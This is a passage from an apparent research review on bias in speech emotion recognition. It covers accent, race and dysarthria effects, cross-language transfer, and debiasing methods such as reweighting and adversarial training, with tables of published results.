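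Emotion recognition could fail on children in a different way. Adults tend to raise their pitch when they are excited or angry, so a model trained on adults might give a calm child with a naturally high-pitched voice too high a score for arousal. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing the model's scores with the judgements of people who know how children sound.

### Valence scores by race and accent

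The most direct evidence on race and accent comes from Slaughter and colleagues, whose results for women and men appear in the previous section. They ran the same test on four other pairs of human speakers, checking whose voices an encoder places closer to pleasant speech.

| Group closer to pleasant speech | Compared with | Speech | Encoders, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | Older people | Same paragraph, read aloud | 15 |
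| People with US accents | People with foreign accents | Same paragraph, read aloud | 15 |
| European Americans | African Americans | Interviews | 14 |
| People without a disability | People with a disability | Same phrases, read aloud | 14 |

When the researchers trained valence models on top of the encoders, the average difference in valence scores was in the same direction for all four pairs. A system with this tendency could score an African American caller as less pleased than a European American caller who sounds equally pleased to human listeners.

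The reading tests are fairly well controlled because everyone says the same words. The interviews are harder to interpret, since one group might have talked about unhappier subjects. Slaughter and colleagues checked for this by running the transcripts through five programs that score the sentiment of text. Only one of 16 scores differed significantly by race, and it was more favourable for the group that the speech models tended to score lower, so the words don't explain the result. But the interviews come from two collections, and if each supplied one racial group, differences in microphones or rooms could have contributed.

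The valence models also learned what pleasant speech sounds like from a very narrow sample of six Caucasian actors aged 19 to 21. Listeners aged 19 to 28 rated the clips. A model trained on a wider range of voices might show smaller differences.

The four comparisons don't measure accuracy, because nobody rated how pleasant the speakers really sounded. The tweet study described earlier did find that models wrongly detect anger more often in African American Vernacular English, but it tested only text.

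### Accents and speech language models

No study seems to have compared how accurately a model recognizes the same emotions in different accents of one language. Several recent studies have tested how speech language models respond to accents in other tasks.

Results from other speech tasks, such as transcribing words or rating speakers, may not carry over to emotion recognition. In a hypothetical test, a model that rates speakers might give the same script a lower score in a Nigerian accent than in an American one. The wording couldn't explain the difference. Rating speakers is closer to emotion recognition than transcription is, but the lower score could still come from errors in recognizing words or from how the model rates fluency. It wouldn't show that the model detected less enthusiasm or more anger.

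The effect of accent also seems to depend heavily on the task. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much models' answers changed with the speaker's accent, using 24 speakers with different first languages. The average score was 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a candidate. The models that were most sensitive to accent also tended to be the most sensitive on a second set of recordings (a rank correlation of 0.76), so the differences between models are unlikely to be chance. But because the scores for the two tasks differ fourfold, neither can be used to predict the effect on emotion labels.

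*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared replies to speakers with six English accents. Replies to speakers with Eastern European accents won only 31.6% of head-to-head comparisons. But the differences in quality were mostly small, and 88% of comparisons for respectfulness were ties. A model can be polite to everyone and still give some speakers slightly less helpful answers. A polite reply would also be weak evidence that the model had recognized the speaker's emotion.

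### How illness can make a voice sound sad

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which the muscles used for speaking are weak or poorly coordinated. It can follow a stroke and also occurs in cerebral palsy and Parkinson's disease. According to *(Dys)Prosody in Parkinson's Disease*, 70% to 90% of people with Parkinson's develop a form of dysarthria with monotonous pitch and loudness, odd pauses and an uneven pace.

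Emotion models rely on these features. Suppose a model has learned that healthy speakers' pitch varies over 10 semitones when they are happy, 6 when they are neutral and 4 when they are sad. If Parkinson's has reduced a man's range by 40%, his pitch will vary over 6 semitones when he is happy and 3.6 when he is neutral. The model would label his happy speech neutral and his neutral speech sad. Slow or slurred speech could have a similar effect, and software that treats low arousal as a lack of interest could mark him down in a job interview.

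Parkinson's disease can affect how people express emotion in speech even when they don't slur their words. *Investigating emotions in Parkinson's disease* describes an experiment by Möbes and colleagues that compared 16 patients who had no signs of dysarthria with 16 healthy people of similar age, gender and education. All of them said the name "Anna" in a happy, sad or neutral tone. The patients used smaller ranges of pitch and loudness than the healthy people.

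Findings from human listeners differ on how much Parkinson's disease impairs the expression of emotion in speech. Pell and colleagues found that listeners struggled to recognize most emotions in English speakers with Parkinson's and often heard anger, happiness and disgust as neutral. In *Assessment of Prosodic Communicative Efficiency in Parkinson's Disease*, by Martens, Van Nuffelen and colleagues (2011), three professionals judged 18 Dutch-speaking patients and 18 healthy speakers. The healthy speakers were better at imitating emphasis, phrase boundaries and the difference between questions and statements, but the two groups did not differ significantly in conveying emotion.

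### Testing emotion models on speakers with dysarthria

The largest direct comparison is by Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database*. They recorded 39 Mandarin speakers with dysarthria after a stroke and 29 healthy speakers, using film and television clips to help them express happiness, sadness, anger and a neutral state. Conventional classifiers recognized the emotion in 78% of the healthy speakers' recordings and 60% of the patients'.

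With about 420 test recordings by patients and 310 by healthy speakers, an 18-point gap is too large to come from the choice of recordings alone. But the groups differed in more than their speech. Of the 39 patients, 26 were men, compared with 11 of the 29 healthy speakers. The patients with severe dysarthria also averaged 2.92 on a depression scale, compared with 1.39 for the healthy group. If the clips cheered these patients up less, their recordings may have contained less happiness to recognize.

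Happiness had the lowest recognition rate, and the classifiers mostly confused it with anger, which doesn't suggest that illness simply makes everyone sound sad. The paper doesn't mention keeping test speakers out of the training set, so both accuracy figures may be too high for new speakers. A product trained only on healthy voices would probably do worse on patients than these classifiers did.

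*The Dysarthric Expressed Emotional Database (DEED)* (Alhinti, Cunningham and Christensen, 2023) includes only four people with dysarthria, three with Parkinson's and one with cerebral palsy, but gives separate results for each. Listeners and two classifiers chose among seven emotions, so guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

| Speaker | Listeners | Better classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Woman with severe dysarthria | 23% | 29% |
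| Second woman | 40% | 38% |
| Man | 43% | 48% |
| Woman with mild dysarthria | 56% | 68% |
| Average for people without dysarthria | 56% | 56% |

Listeners recognized the emotions of the woman with mild dysarthria as easily as those of people without the condition. They judged most recordings of the woman with severe dysarthria to be sad or neutral, and recognized her happiness no more often than chance. An average over people with dysarthria would hide this difference. A company that tested its software only on people with mild dysarthria could wrongly conclude that the condition makes no difference.

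Both the listeners and the classifiers had information about each speaker that a commercial product may lack. The listeners first heard two neutral recordings of each person, so they knew that person's ordinary voice. Each classifier was trained on speech from the same person it was tested on. The results show that the voices carry usable information about emotion, even when severe dysarthria makes the words hard to understand, but they don't show that an ordinary model would detect it.

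In *Recognising Emotions in Dysarthric Speech Using Typical Speech Data*, Alhinti, Cunningham and Christensen (2020) tried to recognise emotion in dysarthric speech by training on speech from people without dysarthria. In a later paper, they described the results as relatively good and took them as a sign that people with dysarthria express emotion partly in the same ways as other people.

Differences in recording conditions could also create or hide a gap in emotion recognition between patients and healthy people. If the two groups record in different rooms, for example, software can tell them apart by background noise. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) lists systems that detect Parkinson's from recordings in one corpus with 81% to 89% accuracy, and warns that few researchers have checked whether such systems use shortcuts like this.

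Comparable tests for autistic people and people with depression seem to be missing. The results for dysarthria can't replace them, because depression and autism affect expression in other ways. A depressed person may speak in a flat voice despite having full control of their speech muscles.

### What transcription errors can and can't predict

Researchers know much more about bias in transcription. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2020 that transcription systems made more errors for Black speakers. Lin and colleagues cite this finding in *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* as an example of software that works less well for a minority. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) summarizes similar evidence on accents, including lower error rates for American and Canadian English than for non-native accents.

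Transcription can be much less accurate for people with dysarthria. In *EasyCall corpus* (2021), one commercial system had a word error rate of 6.6% for healthy speakers and 61.9% for speakers with dysarthria. A second system's rates were 27% and 135%. The rate can exceed 100% because it also counts words that the software adds. But *Automatic Assessment of Intelligibility in Noise in Parkinson Disease* found no evidence of a difference between healthy speakers and people with dysarthria from Parkinson's, so transcription results for one group of patients don't necessarily hold for another.

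Emotion recognition is likely to have some of these problems too, because it often shares components with transcription software. Seven of the 16 encoders that Slaughter and colleagues tested come from Whisper, a family of transcription models, and an encoder that represents an accent poorly may give an emotion classifier less useful information. Speech language models and other systems that use both a speaker's words and the sound of the voice can also pick the wrong emotion because they misrecognize a word.

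Transcription and emotion recognition depend on different parts of the speech signal. An accent that changes vowels can cause transcription errors without affecting the loudness and pitch that distinguish anger from sadness. In Parkinson's, software may transcribe every word correctly while the speaker's narrow range of pitch makes a cheerful sentence sound neutral. A group's transcription error rate therefore doesn't reliably show how well a system recognizes that group's emotions.

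The tasks also differ in how researchers count errors. They can check a transcript against the words the speaker said, but they score an emotion model against annotators' labels. A bias that the model shares with the annotators therefore wouldn't lower its measured accuracy.

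## How well do the systems work in other languages and cultures?

Speech emotion models usually lose accuracy in a language they weren't trained on, but they still do much better than guessing. It is hard to tell how much of the loss comes from the language, because a test in a new language nearly always uses a new corpus too, and changing the corpus can lower accuracy even within English. Training on a few hours of labelled speech in the new language can recover much of the lost accuracy.

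### Three reasons for a drop in accuracy

The first possible cause is that languages have different sound systems. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words: "ma" means "mother" with a high, level tone and "scold" with a falling one. A model trained on English, where a sharp fall in pitch can signal irritation, might mistake the falling tone for irritation. Languages also differ in rhythm and in how much pitch normally varies.

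Geng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages*, measured these features in Mandarin, German and English recordings. After allowing for language and gender, average pitch was 4.8 semitones higher in angry speech than in neutral speech and 4.6 semitones higher in happy speech, both about 30% higher in frequency. Raised pitch can therefore separate anger and happiness from neutral speech, but not from each other. Pitch was highest for happiness in Mandarin and for anger in German and English, and speaking rate varied significantly with emotion only in Mandarin. However, one male actor recorded all of the German speech, so some of these differences between languages may be due to how he speaks.

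The second cause is that customs about showing emotion differ. If people in one country are expected to keep their voices down when they complain, a model trained on louder anger from another country will miss their anger, even if the two languages sound similar. Customs can also differ between countries that share a language.

The third cause is how researchers make corpora. According to *Review and Comparative Analysis of Databases for Speech Emotion Recognition*, actors often record in soundproof studios and may prepare by recalling a time when they felt the emotion strongly. Podcasts and talk shows are made very differently. The labels also differ. In most of the acted corpora in *VoxEmo*, they give the emotion the actor intended, while in the natural ones they give the emotion annotators perceived.

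A change of training corpus can lower performance even within English. *VoxEmo* trained the speech language model Qwen2-Audio on one English corpus at a time. On CREMA-D, the model's macro-F1 was 0.91 after training on CREMA-D and between 0.77 and 0.87 after training on one of three other English corpora.

In *Learning More with Less*, Gong, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a four-emotion classifier on two English corpora, MSP-Podcast and IEMOCAP, and tested it on four other corpora. Macro-F1 was 0.75 on German, 0.57 on Bangla, 0.55 on Urdu and 0.51 on RAVDESS, which is in English. Because the model did worst in the only language it was trained on, its low Urdu score isn't enough to show that the change of language was the problem.

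### A design that could separate the causes

Most cross-lingual tests change all three things at once. Researchers would have to change one at a time to separate their effects. The scores below are invented examples for a model trained on American English podcasts.

| Test recordings | What changes from the row above | Score |
|---|---|---|
| American English, same corpus | – | 0.60 |
| American English, new corpus | Recording and labelling | 0.50 |
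| Indian English, made the same way as the new corpus | Culture | 0.45 |
| Hindi, from the same Indian speakers | Sound system | 0.37 |

Of the fall of 0.23, the change of corpus would account for 0.10, culture for 0.05 and the sound system for 0.08. These three effects can't be fully separated, because Indian English also has its own accent and bilingual people may express emotion differently in each language. Listeners from each community would also have to label the recordings. No published study seems to have completed all four steps.

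Some studies use a single corpus with speakers of more than one language, which removes many differences in recording but not those in culture. *Learning Emotion-discriminative Representations for Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026), for example, uses the Emotional Speech Database in its transfer experiments. This corpus has ten English and ten Mandarin speakers.

*How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?* (Halmai and Gosztolya, 2026) provides the most closely matched comparison between languages for everyday speech. It uses MSP-Podcast and the Taiwanese BIIC-Podcast, which share an annotation protocol. Halmai and Gosztolya trained one model on 104 hours of English and another on 102 hours of Mandarin, then tested both on Mandarin. On the development data, the English model's correlation with the human ratings was only about 0.05 to 0.1 lower than the Mandarin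 model's. Most cross-lingual tests report a much larger loss, which suggests that differences between corpora cause a good part of the usual drop. The remaining gap isn't purely linguistic either, because different people labelled the two corpora and BIIC-Podcast also contains material other than podcasts.

### How well people recognize emotion in unfamiliar languages

In a 2001 experiment, Klaus Scherer, Rainer Banse and Harald Wallbott played nonsense sentences spoken by German actors to listeners in nine countries. The listeners chose the emotion from five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. They were right 66% of the time overall, with a high of 74% in Germany and a low of 52% in Indonesia, and accuracy tended to fall as the listeners' language became less like German. The mistakes followed a similar pattern in every country.

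All of the actors were German, so the 22-point difference between Germany and Indonesia may not come entirely from the own-group advantage. The experiment didn't test whether Indonesians would do better than Germans with Indonesian voices. To measure the advantage, researchers need speakers and listeners from both groups.

Geng and colleagues tested only six Chinese and six German listeners. Neither group had learned the other's language, and both spoke English well. Each person judged 48 clips per language, choosing among four emotions. The table compares the listeners with models trained on one language.

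| | Mandarin speech | German speech | English speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese listeners | 79.5% | 73.3% | 63.5% |
| German listeners | 82.6% | 91.7% | 73.6% |
| Model trained on Mandarin | 91.4% | 62.8% | Not tested |
| Model trained on German | 52.2% | 98.9% | Not tested |

The German listeners were better at everything, including Mandarin. Averaging over both groups allows for this:

own language: (79.5 + 91.7) ÷ 2 = 85.6%

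other group's language: (73.3 + 82.6) ÷ 2 ≈ 78.0%

The own-group advantage is about 8 points. This figure is rough because there were so few listeners, but the 37 studies that Laukka and Elfenbein pooled leave little doubt that an advantage exists.

Listeners' accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points when they moved from their own language to the other group's, while the models' accuracy fell by 29 and 47 points. This comparison is unfair to the models because they had been trained on other clips from their home corpus. The German corpus has only one speaker, so the model trained on German was tested on a voice it had been trained on. A fairer comparison uses only accuracy on the unfamiliar language. With extra tuning, the models reached 70.7% on German and 58.5% on Mandarin, about 3 and 24 points below the listeners.

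Both the Chinese listeners and the model trained on Mandarin often labelled the German actor's happy speech neutral, while German listeners recognized 94% of it as happy. He evidently expressed happiness in a way that Germans recognized more easily than Chinese listeners did, but one actor is too few to show how common this is.

### Scores by language

The first large multilingual benchmark was *EmoBox*, in which Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested ten encoders on 32 corpora in 14 languages. They trained and tested each model on the same corpus. The best macro-F1 was 0.97 on ASED, an acted corpus in Amharic, but only 0.77 on CREMA-D. These scores mostly reflect how easy each corpus is, so they are not evidence that the models recognize emotion better in Amharic speakers than in Americans. The team also tested models on corpora other than the ones used for training, but only in English.

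*VoxEmo* extends this work to 35 corpora, 15 languages and two speech language models. The table gives macro-F1 for Qwen2-Audio on some of the acted corpora, before and after training on part of the same corpus. The last column gives the best *EmoBox* result.

| Corpus | Language | Emotions | No further training | After training | *EmoBox* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D | English | 6 | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
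| EMNS | English | 8 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| CaFE | French | 7 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Emozionalmente | Italian | 7 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| CASIA | Mandarin | 6 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| AESDD | Greek | 5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| ASED | Amharic | 5 | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The two English corpora are at opposite ends of the range of untrained scores, so the table can't be used to rank languages. The untrained scores are also inflated, because each is the best result from five prompts.

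After training, Qwen2-Audio beat the *EmoBox* result on seven of the 11 corpora with at least 5,000 clips, but on none of the nine with fewer than 1,000. Most under-resourced languages have small corpora, so a smaller classifier on top of a speech encoder may still be the better choice for them.

*MERaLiON-SER* (2025) presents a model for English and Southeast Asian languages. It reports average recall of 64% to 70% on three English corpora and about 57% to 60% on one Mandarin corpus and one Indonesian corpus. These corpora differ in style as well as language.

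*ERM-MinMaxGAP* allows a closer comparison because it uses dubbed episodes of *Friends*, so the scenes are the same in each language. With audio alone, the five speech language models averaged 44% accuracy in English, 36% in German and 32% in Japanese. But Voxtral-Mini-3B did better in Japanese (49%) than in English (39%).

The researchers then trained Qwen2-Audio on all three languages, and it reached 61% in English and 51% in both German and Japanese. The training data had equal numbers of English and Japanese lines, so a shortage of labelled Japanese lines can't explain the remaining gap between those two languages. The encoder may represent English better, or the labels carried over from English may be causing the gap.

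### Amharic, Bangla and Urdu

Most languages have no emotion corpus, and the corpora that exist often contain very little speech. The table uses figures from *VoxEmo*, which lists 324 usable hours for MSP-Podcast.

| Language | Corpus | Speakers | Clips | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | ASED | 65 | 2,474 | 2.1 |
| Bangla | SUBESCO | 20 | 7,000 | 7.8 |
| Urdu | URDU | 38 | 400 | 0.3 |
| Persian | ShEMO | 87 | 2,838 | 3.3 |
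| Turkish | TurEV-DB | 6 | 1,735 | 0.5 |
| Thai | THAI-SER | 200 | 27,854 | 41.6 |

Some emotions are rare or missing in a language's data. *Semantics-Aware Generative Latent Data Augmentation for Learning in Low-Resource Domains* (2026) lists the hours of speech for each emotion in a similar collection. The Persian data has 0.02 hours of fearful speech, a little more than a minute. The Amharic data has no disgust or surprise, and the Urdu and Turkish data have no disgust, fear or surprise.

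A model trained on the Amharic dataset ASED scored 0.97 in *EmoBox*, which shows that a model can learn the dataset's scripted performances almost perfectly. Qwen2-Audio scored 0.39 without training on ASED, compared with about 0.20 for guessing among five emotions. Because ASED contains only acted speech, neither score is a good guide to how well the models would recognize emotion in everyday Amharic.

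Two studies of Urdu reached conflicting results. The English classifier that Gong and colleagues built scored 0.55 without any Urdu training data, while Qwen2-Audio stayed below 0.40 even after training on part of the Urdu corpus. The studies divided the data differently, and with 400 clips the results can change a lot from one split to another. On Bangla, the English classifier was 62% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing. That is good evidence that some emotional cues carry over from English to Bangla, but a product that is wrong more than a third of the time on four acted emotions isn't ready for use in a clinic or a call centre.

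### Adapting a model with a little labelled speech

The simplest transfer method is to train a model on a large English corpus, then continue training it on a small corpus in the target language. The model keeps what it has learned about features such as loudness and arousal, and adjusts it to the new speakers and labels.

Halmai and Gosztolya measured how much Mandarin this takes. They compared adapted models with one trained on 102 hours of Mandarin and no emotional English speech. The figures are correlations with the human ratings on the test set.

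| Scale | 102 hours of Mandarin | English model, adapted | Mandarin used to adapt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arousal | 0.61 | 0.62 | 10 hours |
| Valence | 0.37 | 0.36 | 20 hours |
| Dominance | 0.13 | 0.18 | 10 hours |

Even two hours were enough to match the Mandarin model on arousal. The valence result is less certain, because every adapted model had a significantly lower correlation than the Mandarin model on the development data. Dominance scores were too low to be useful with either method.

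Experiments by Geng and colleagues suggest that labelled emotional recordings in the new language improve accuracy far more than an encoder trained on that language. On German speech, a Mandarin encoder with a classifier trained on Mandarin emotions was right 62.8% of the time. Training the classifier on German emotional recordings instead raised this to 98.5%, and switching to a German encoder as well added only 0.4 percentage points. On Mandarin speech, the corresponding steps raised accuracy from 52.2% to 84.2% and then to 91.4%. Some of the gain from the labelled recordings must come from learning the voices and recording conditions of the test corpus.

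### Using unlabelled speech

Gong and colleagues tried to adapt a model without any emotion labels in the target language. They first trained the encoder on ordinary German, Urdu and Bangla speech from many people. Their contrastive method moves the encoder's vectors for two clips closer together if the clips have the same speaker, and further apart if they don't. This is meant to stop the encoder from relying on features found only in English. They then trained a classifier on the encoder's output to recognize emotions, using only English recordings.

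Their second method, called Bootstrap Your Own Latent, needs no speaker labels. It distorts each clip in two ways and trains the model to give both versions similar vectors, while also training it on English emotion labels.

| Macro-F1 | English training only | Contrastive | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Bangla | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Urdu | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

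These are large gains for methods that need no new emotion labels. On Urdu, the contrastive method raised accuracy for men from 54% to 73% but lowered it for women from 74% to 41%. The overall score still rose because 86% of the Urdu clips are of men.

### Translating emotional speech

Another approach is to make training data by machine translation. *Improving Speech Emotion Recognition in Under-Resourced Languages via Speech-to-Speech Translation* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) started with 236 hours of labelled English speech from MSP-Podcast. A system called Seamless Expressive translated each clip into spoken German, French, Italian or Spanish while trying to preserve its rhythm, pauses and vocal style. Each translation kept the emotion label of the English original. Software then discarded clips that were in the wrong language.

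Lin and colleagues then selected the useful translations. They trained a first model on the small existing corpus in the target language, such as 0.28 hours of Italian. They kept a translated clip only if this model predicted the right emotion and its probabilities were reasonably close to the English listeners' votes. They trained a second model on the original corpus plus the selected clips, used it to select clips again, and then trained the final model.

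Macro-F1 rose in all 16 combinations of four encoders and four languages. The median gain was only 1.2 points, but the largest, for French, was 11.7. The table shows results for one encoder, emotion2vec, including tests in which the researchers changed parts of the method.

| Training data | German | French | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small target-language corpus only | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
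| Plus selected translations from English | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Plus all translations from English | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Plus selected translations without vocal style | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Plus selected English clips, untranslated | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Plus selected translations from Mandarin | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

A translated clip may have Italian words but an American way of sounding angry. A model trained on many such clips could learn to identify anger in Italian speech by how Americans express it. The heavy losses without selection are consistent with this problem, but also with simpler explanations, such as poor translations, artificial voices, or the difference between podcast speech and the acted speech in the test corpora.

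Selection gives some protection because it removes clips whose emotion the Italian model doesn't recognize. But that model has learned from only a few Italian actors, so selection checks whether a clip resembles their acting, which may not be how most Italians express anger. Selection could also remove good examples of expression that the actors never produced.

Translations from Mandarin lowered the score in three of the four languages. Lin and colleagues suspect that Mandarin speakers convey emotion more subtly and that the translation system misses the cues. If so, how emotion is expressed in the source language affects the translated data. However, the Mandarin corpus is also smaller and has different annotators, which could also explain the lower scores.

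Italian listeners could test the objection directly by labeling the translated clips without seeing the English labels. If they often heard a different emotion, the objection would be correct. The method also needs an expressive translation system for the target language, which limits its use where data is scarcest. Lin and colleagues didn't test it on a language like Amharic or Urdu.

### Is vocal emotion universal?

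Universalists believe people everywhere express basic emotions with much the same changes of voice, perhaps because strong feeling affects everyone's breathing and muscle tension. Others believe people learn most vocal expression from their culture, as they learn gestures and manners. Many researchers take a position in between.

The view that each culture has its own arbitrary code for expressing emotion is hard to defend, because Indonesian listeners recognized German actors' emotions more than half the time. People may learn foreign ways of expressing emotion from films, but that can't explain how a classifier with an English encoder and English emotion labels recognized emotion in Bangla. The actors, however, may have learned their performances partly from international films, which would make acted corpora from different countries more alike than everyday speech in those countries.

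The human results don't fit the extreme universalist view either, because listeners recognize emotions better in speakers from their own group. Most model results don't help determine how large the cultural part is. A 30-point drop between two corpora could come largely from differences in microphones, actors and labels, and a model that recovers after ten hours of adaptation may have learned any of these differences.

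Halmai and Gosztolya take their results as evidence that arousal is relatively independent of language, while valence and dominance are language-specific. This is plausible, because a raised voice is probably a more physical reaction than a pleasant tone. But before any adaptation, the English model trailed the Mandarin one by roughly the same amount on all three scales. The Mandarin model also predicted valence poorly in its own language, so valence may simply be harder to hear in these recordings.

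## Can training methods close the gaps without new recordings?

Training methods can partly close the gaps. If a corpus has at least some recordings of each emotion from both women and men, a change in training can cut the gender gap by about half, sometimes with little loss of accuracy. Nearly all of the evidence concerns gender, and most of it comes from two English corpora that researchers skewed on purpose. None of these methods can make up for a complete lack of recordings from a group.

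### Making rare recordings count for more

Reweighting multiplies the model's error on each training recording by

weight = recordings of the emotion ÷ recordings of the emotion from the speaker's group

In the skewed version of CREMA-D described earlier, for example, one training set has 58 sad recordings by women and two by men. Each of the women's recordings gets a weight of 60 ÷ 58 ≈ 1.03, and each of the men's gets 60 ÷ 2 = 30. The two groups then have equal influence on what the model learns about sadness, so gender stops being a clue to the label. But each of the men's recordings now counts as much as 29 of the women's, so anything peculiar to that recording also has more influence on the model.

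Downsampling reaches the same balance by deleting recordings. In this example, it keeps the men's two sad recordings and two of the women's, chosen at random. Over all six emotions, it would keep only 166 of the 1,776 training recordings. On the skewed version of MSP-Podcast, it would keep 2,754 of 29,023, a loss of more than 90% of the training data in both cases.

### Changing what the model minimizes

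Other methods keep every recording and change the quantity that training tries to reduce. Group distributionally robust optimization replaces the average error over all recordings with the error of the worst-off group:

objective = max (women's average error, men's average error)

If women's average error is 0.9 and men's is 0.6, training works only on reducing the women's error until it is no longer the larger. This can fail when a group is small, because a model easily memorizes a few hundred recordings and then has almost no training error on them. A size-adjusted version therefore adds λ ÷ √n to each group's error, where n is the group's number of recordings. With λ = 4 and the CREMA-D training set above, this adds 0.21 for women and 0.11 for men.

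As published, both formulas compare women with men across all emotions combined. A model could have the same average error for women and men but still miss sadness in men's speech and neutral emotion in women's, which may be why these methods narrowed the gaps less than reweighting did.

Adversarial training tries to remove information about gender from the model. A second network guesses the speaker's gender from the model's internal representation of the recording, and the model learns to recognize emotion while making those guesses fail:

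objective = emotion error − λ × gender-guessing error

Training a model not to detect gender can keep it from using gender as a shortcut, but the model may need that information to interpret the voice. A pitch of 180 hertz is high for a man who normally speaks at 120 and low for a woman who normally speaks at 200, so it could mean excitement in the man and calm in the woman. In their survey of speech software, Lin and colleagues say that this kind of training can be unstable and that other software can often still recover the attribute. They also cite an experiment in which removing accent information from a transcription model widened the gap in errors between accents.

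A more direct method adds the measured gaps to the objective:

objective = emotion error + λ × (true-positive-rate gap + false-positive-rate gap)

Each training step uses only 32 recordings. Many steps will include no recordings of sad men, so a gap calculated from a single step is very noisy.

### Methods that need no group labels

Several methods assume that a model learns easy shortcuts first. One of them, Learning from Failure, trains two models side by side and encourages the first to rely on whatever is easiest. The second model then weights each recording by

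weight = first model's error ÷ (first model's error + second model's error)

A neutral recording by a man, which fits the skew, might have an error of 0.1 from the first model and 0.4 from the second, and get a weight of 0.2. A sad recording by a man might have errors of 2.0 and 0.5 and get a weight of 0.8. The first model's errors thus serve as a substitute for group labels. However, the first model will also fail on noisy recordings and on those with doubtful labels, which are common in emotion corpora, so the second model will concentrate on those too.

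Low Variance Regularization pulls the model's vectors for recordings of the same emotion towards a common centre, so that differences between voices matter less.

### Thirteen methods compared

Lin and colleagues tested 13 methods in *EMO-Debias*, eight that use gender labels and five that don't. They trained on the skewed data with a 1:20 gender ratio. The table gives the main results with WavLM as the encoder. The last row shows ordinary training on data with equal numbers of women's and men's recordings for each emotion.

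| Method | MSP-Podcast macro-F1 | MSP-Podcast true-positive-rate gap | MSP-Podcast parity gap | CREMA-D macro-F1 | CREMA-D true-positive-rate gap | CREMA-D parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Reweighting | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Downsampling | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Worst-group error | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
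| Worst-group error, size-adjusted | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Gap penalty | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Adversarial training | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Learning from Failure | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Low Variance Regularization | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Balanced data, ordinary training | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

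On MSP-Podcast, reweighting narrowed the true-positive-rate gap as far as balanced data did, but macro-F1 fell to 0.37, compared with 0.41 for balanced data. On CREMA-D, reweighting didn't lower macro-F1, but it left a gap of 0.17, compared with 0.10 for balanced data. This isn't surprising, since one of the training sets had only two sad recordings by men. Results with a second encoder, XLS-R, were similar. Reweighting cut the gap from 0.18 to 0.07 on MSP-Podcast and from 0.25 to 0.14 on CREMA-D, while macro-F1 fell by 0.05 and 0.01.

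Adversarial training narrowed the parity gap but greatly widened the true-positive-rate gap. Lin and colleagues suggest that when a recording can carry several emotions, removing information about gender also disturbs the relationships among the emotions. Earlier studies that allowed only one emotion per recording found the method effective.

The adversarial results are strange enough to need checking. On CREMA-D, the gap in F1 between women and men also rose to 0.66, although overall macro-F1 stayed at 0.64. If both figures are right, F1 for a typical emotion would have to be about 0.9 for one gender and under 0.3 for the other. A model that scored 0.65 before seems unlikely to reach 0.9 for either. The same pattern would appear if the software had counted one gender's scores as zero. Until someone repeats the experiment, it is weak evidence that adversarial training backfires.

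The paper's summary is also more favourable than its tables. Lin and colleagues write that with WavLM, eight methods reduced all four measures of bias on both corpora. Only reweighting and downsampling did so in the published figures, which are given to two decimal places. The other six methods each left at least one measure unchanged, and two of the six slightly widened the F1 gap on CREMA-D. Lin and colleagues say reweighting achieved a macro-F1 comparable to ordinary training, but on MSP-Podcast it was 12% to 14% lower. They also recommend Low Variance Regularization when gender labels are missing, but with XLS-R on MSP-Podcast it widened all four gaps, and the true-positive-rate gap rose from 0.18 to 0.25.

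Reweighting and downsampling produced changes too large and consistent to be due to chance. Learning from Failure produced a change of 0.01, which is far too small to count as an improvement.

### Guessing the missing labels

Many corpora don't list speakers' gender, so in *Mitigating Subgroup Disparities*, Lin and colleagues tried two substitutes for gender labels on the skewed CREMA-D. In separate tests, they used the gender detection model mentioned earlier and sorted the recordings into 16 clusters of similar voices, treating each cluster as a group. The table shows the true-positive-rate gap between women and men, which was 0.278 with ordinary training.

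| Method | True gender labels | Guessed labels | Voice clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.171 | 0.197 | 0.237 |
| Downsampling | 0.094 | 0.137 | 0.201 |
| Worst-group error | 0.199 | 0.229 | 0.228 |
| Worst-group error, size-adjusted | 0.185 | 0.229 | 0.223 |
| Average reduction | 42% | 29% | 20% |

Macro-F1 fell by 4% to 5% on average with each kind of label. Downsampling accounts for much of that drop, since reweighting alone reduced macro-F1 by at most 1.4%. The clusters reduced the parity gap by only 5% on average.

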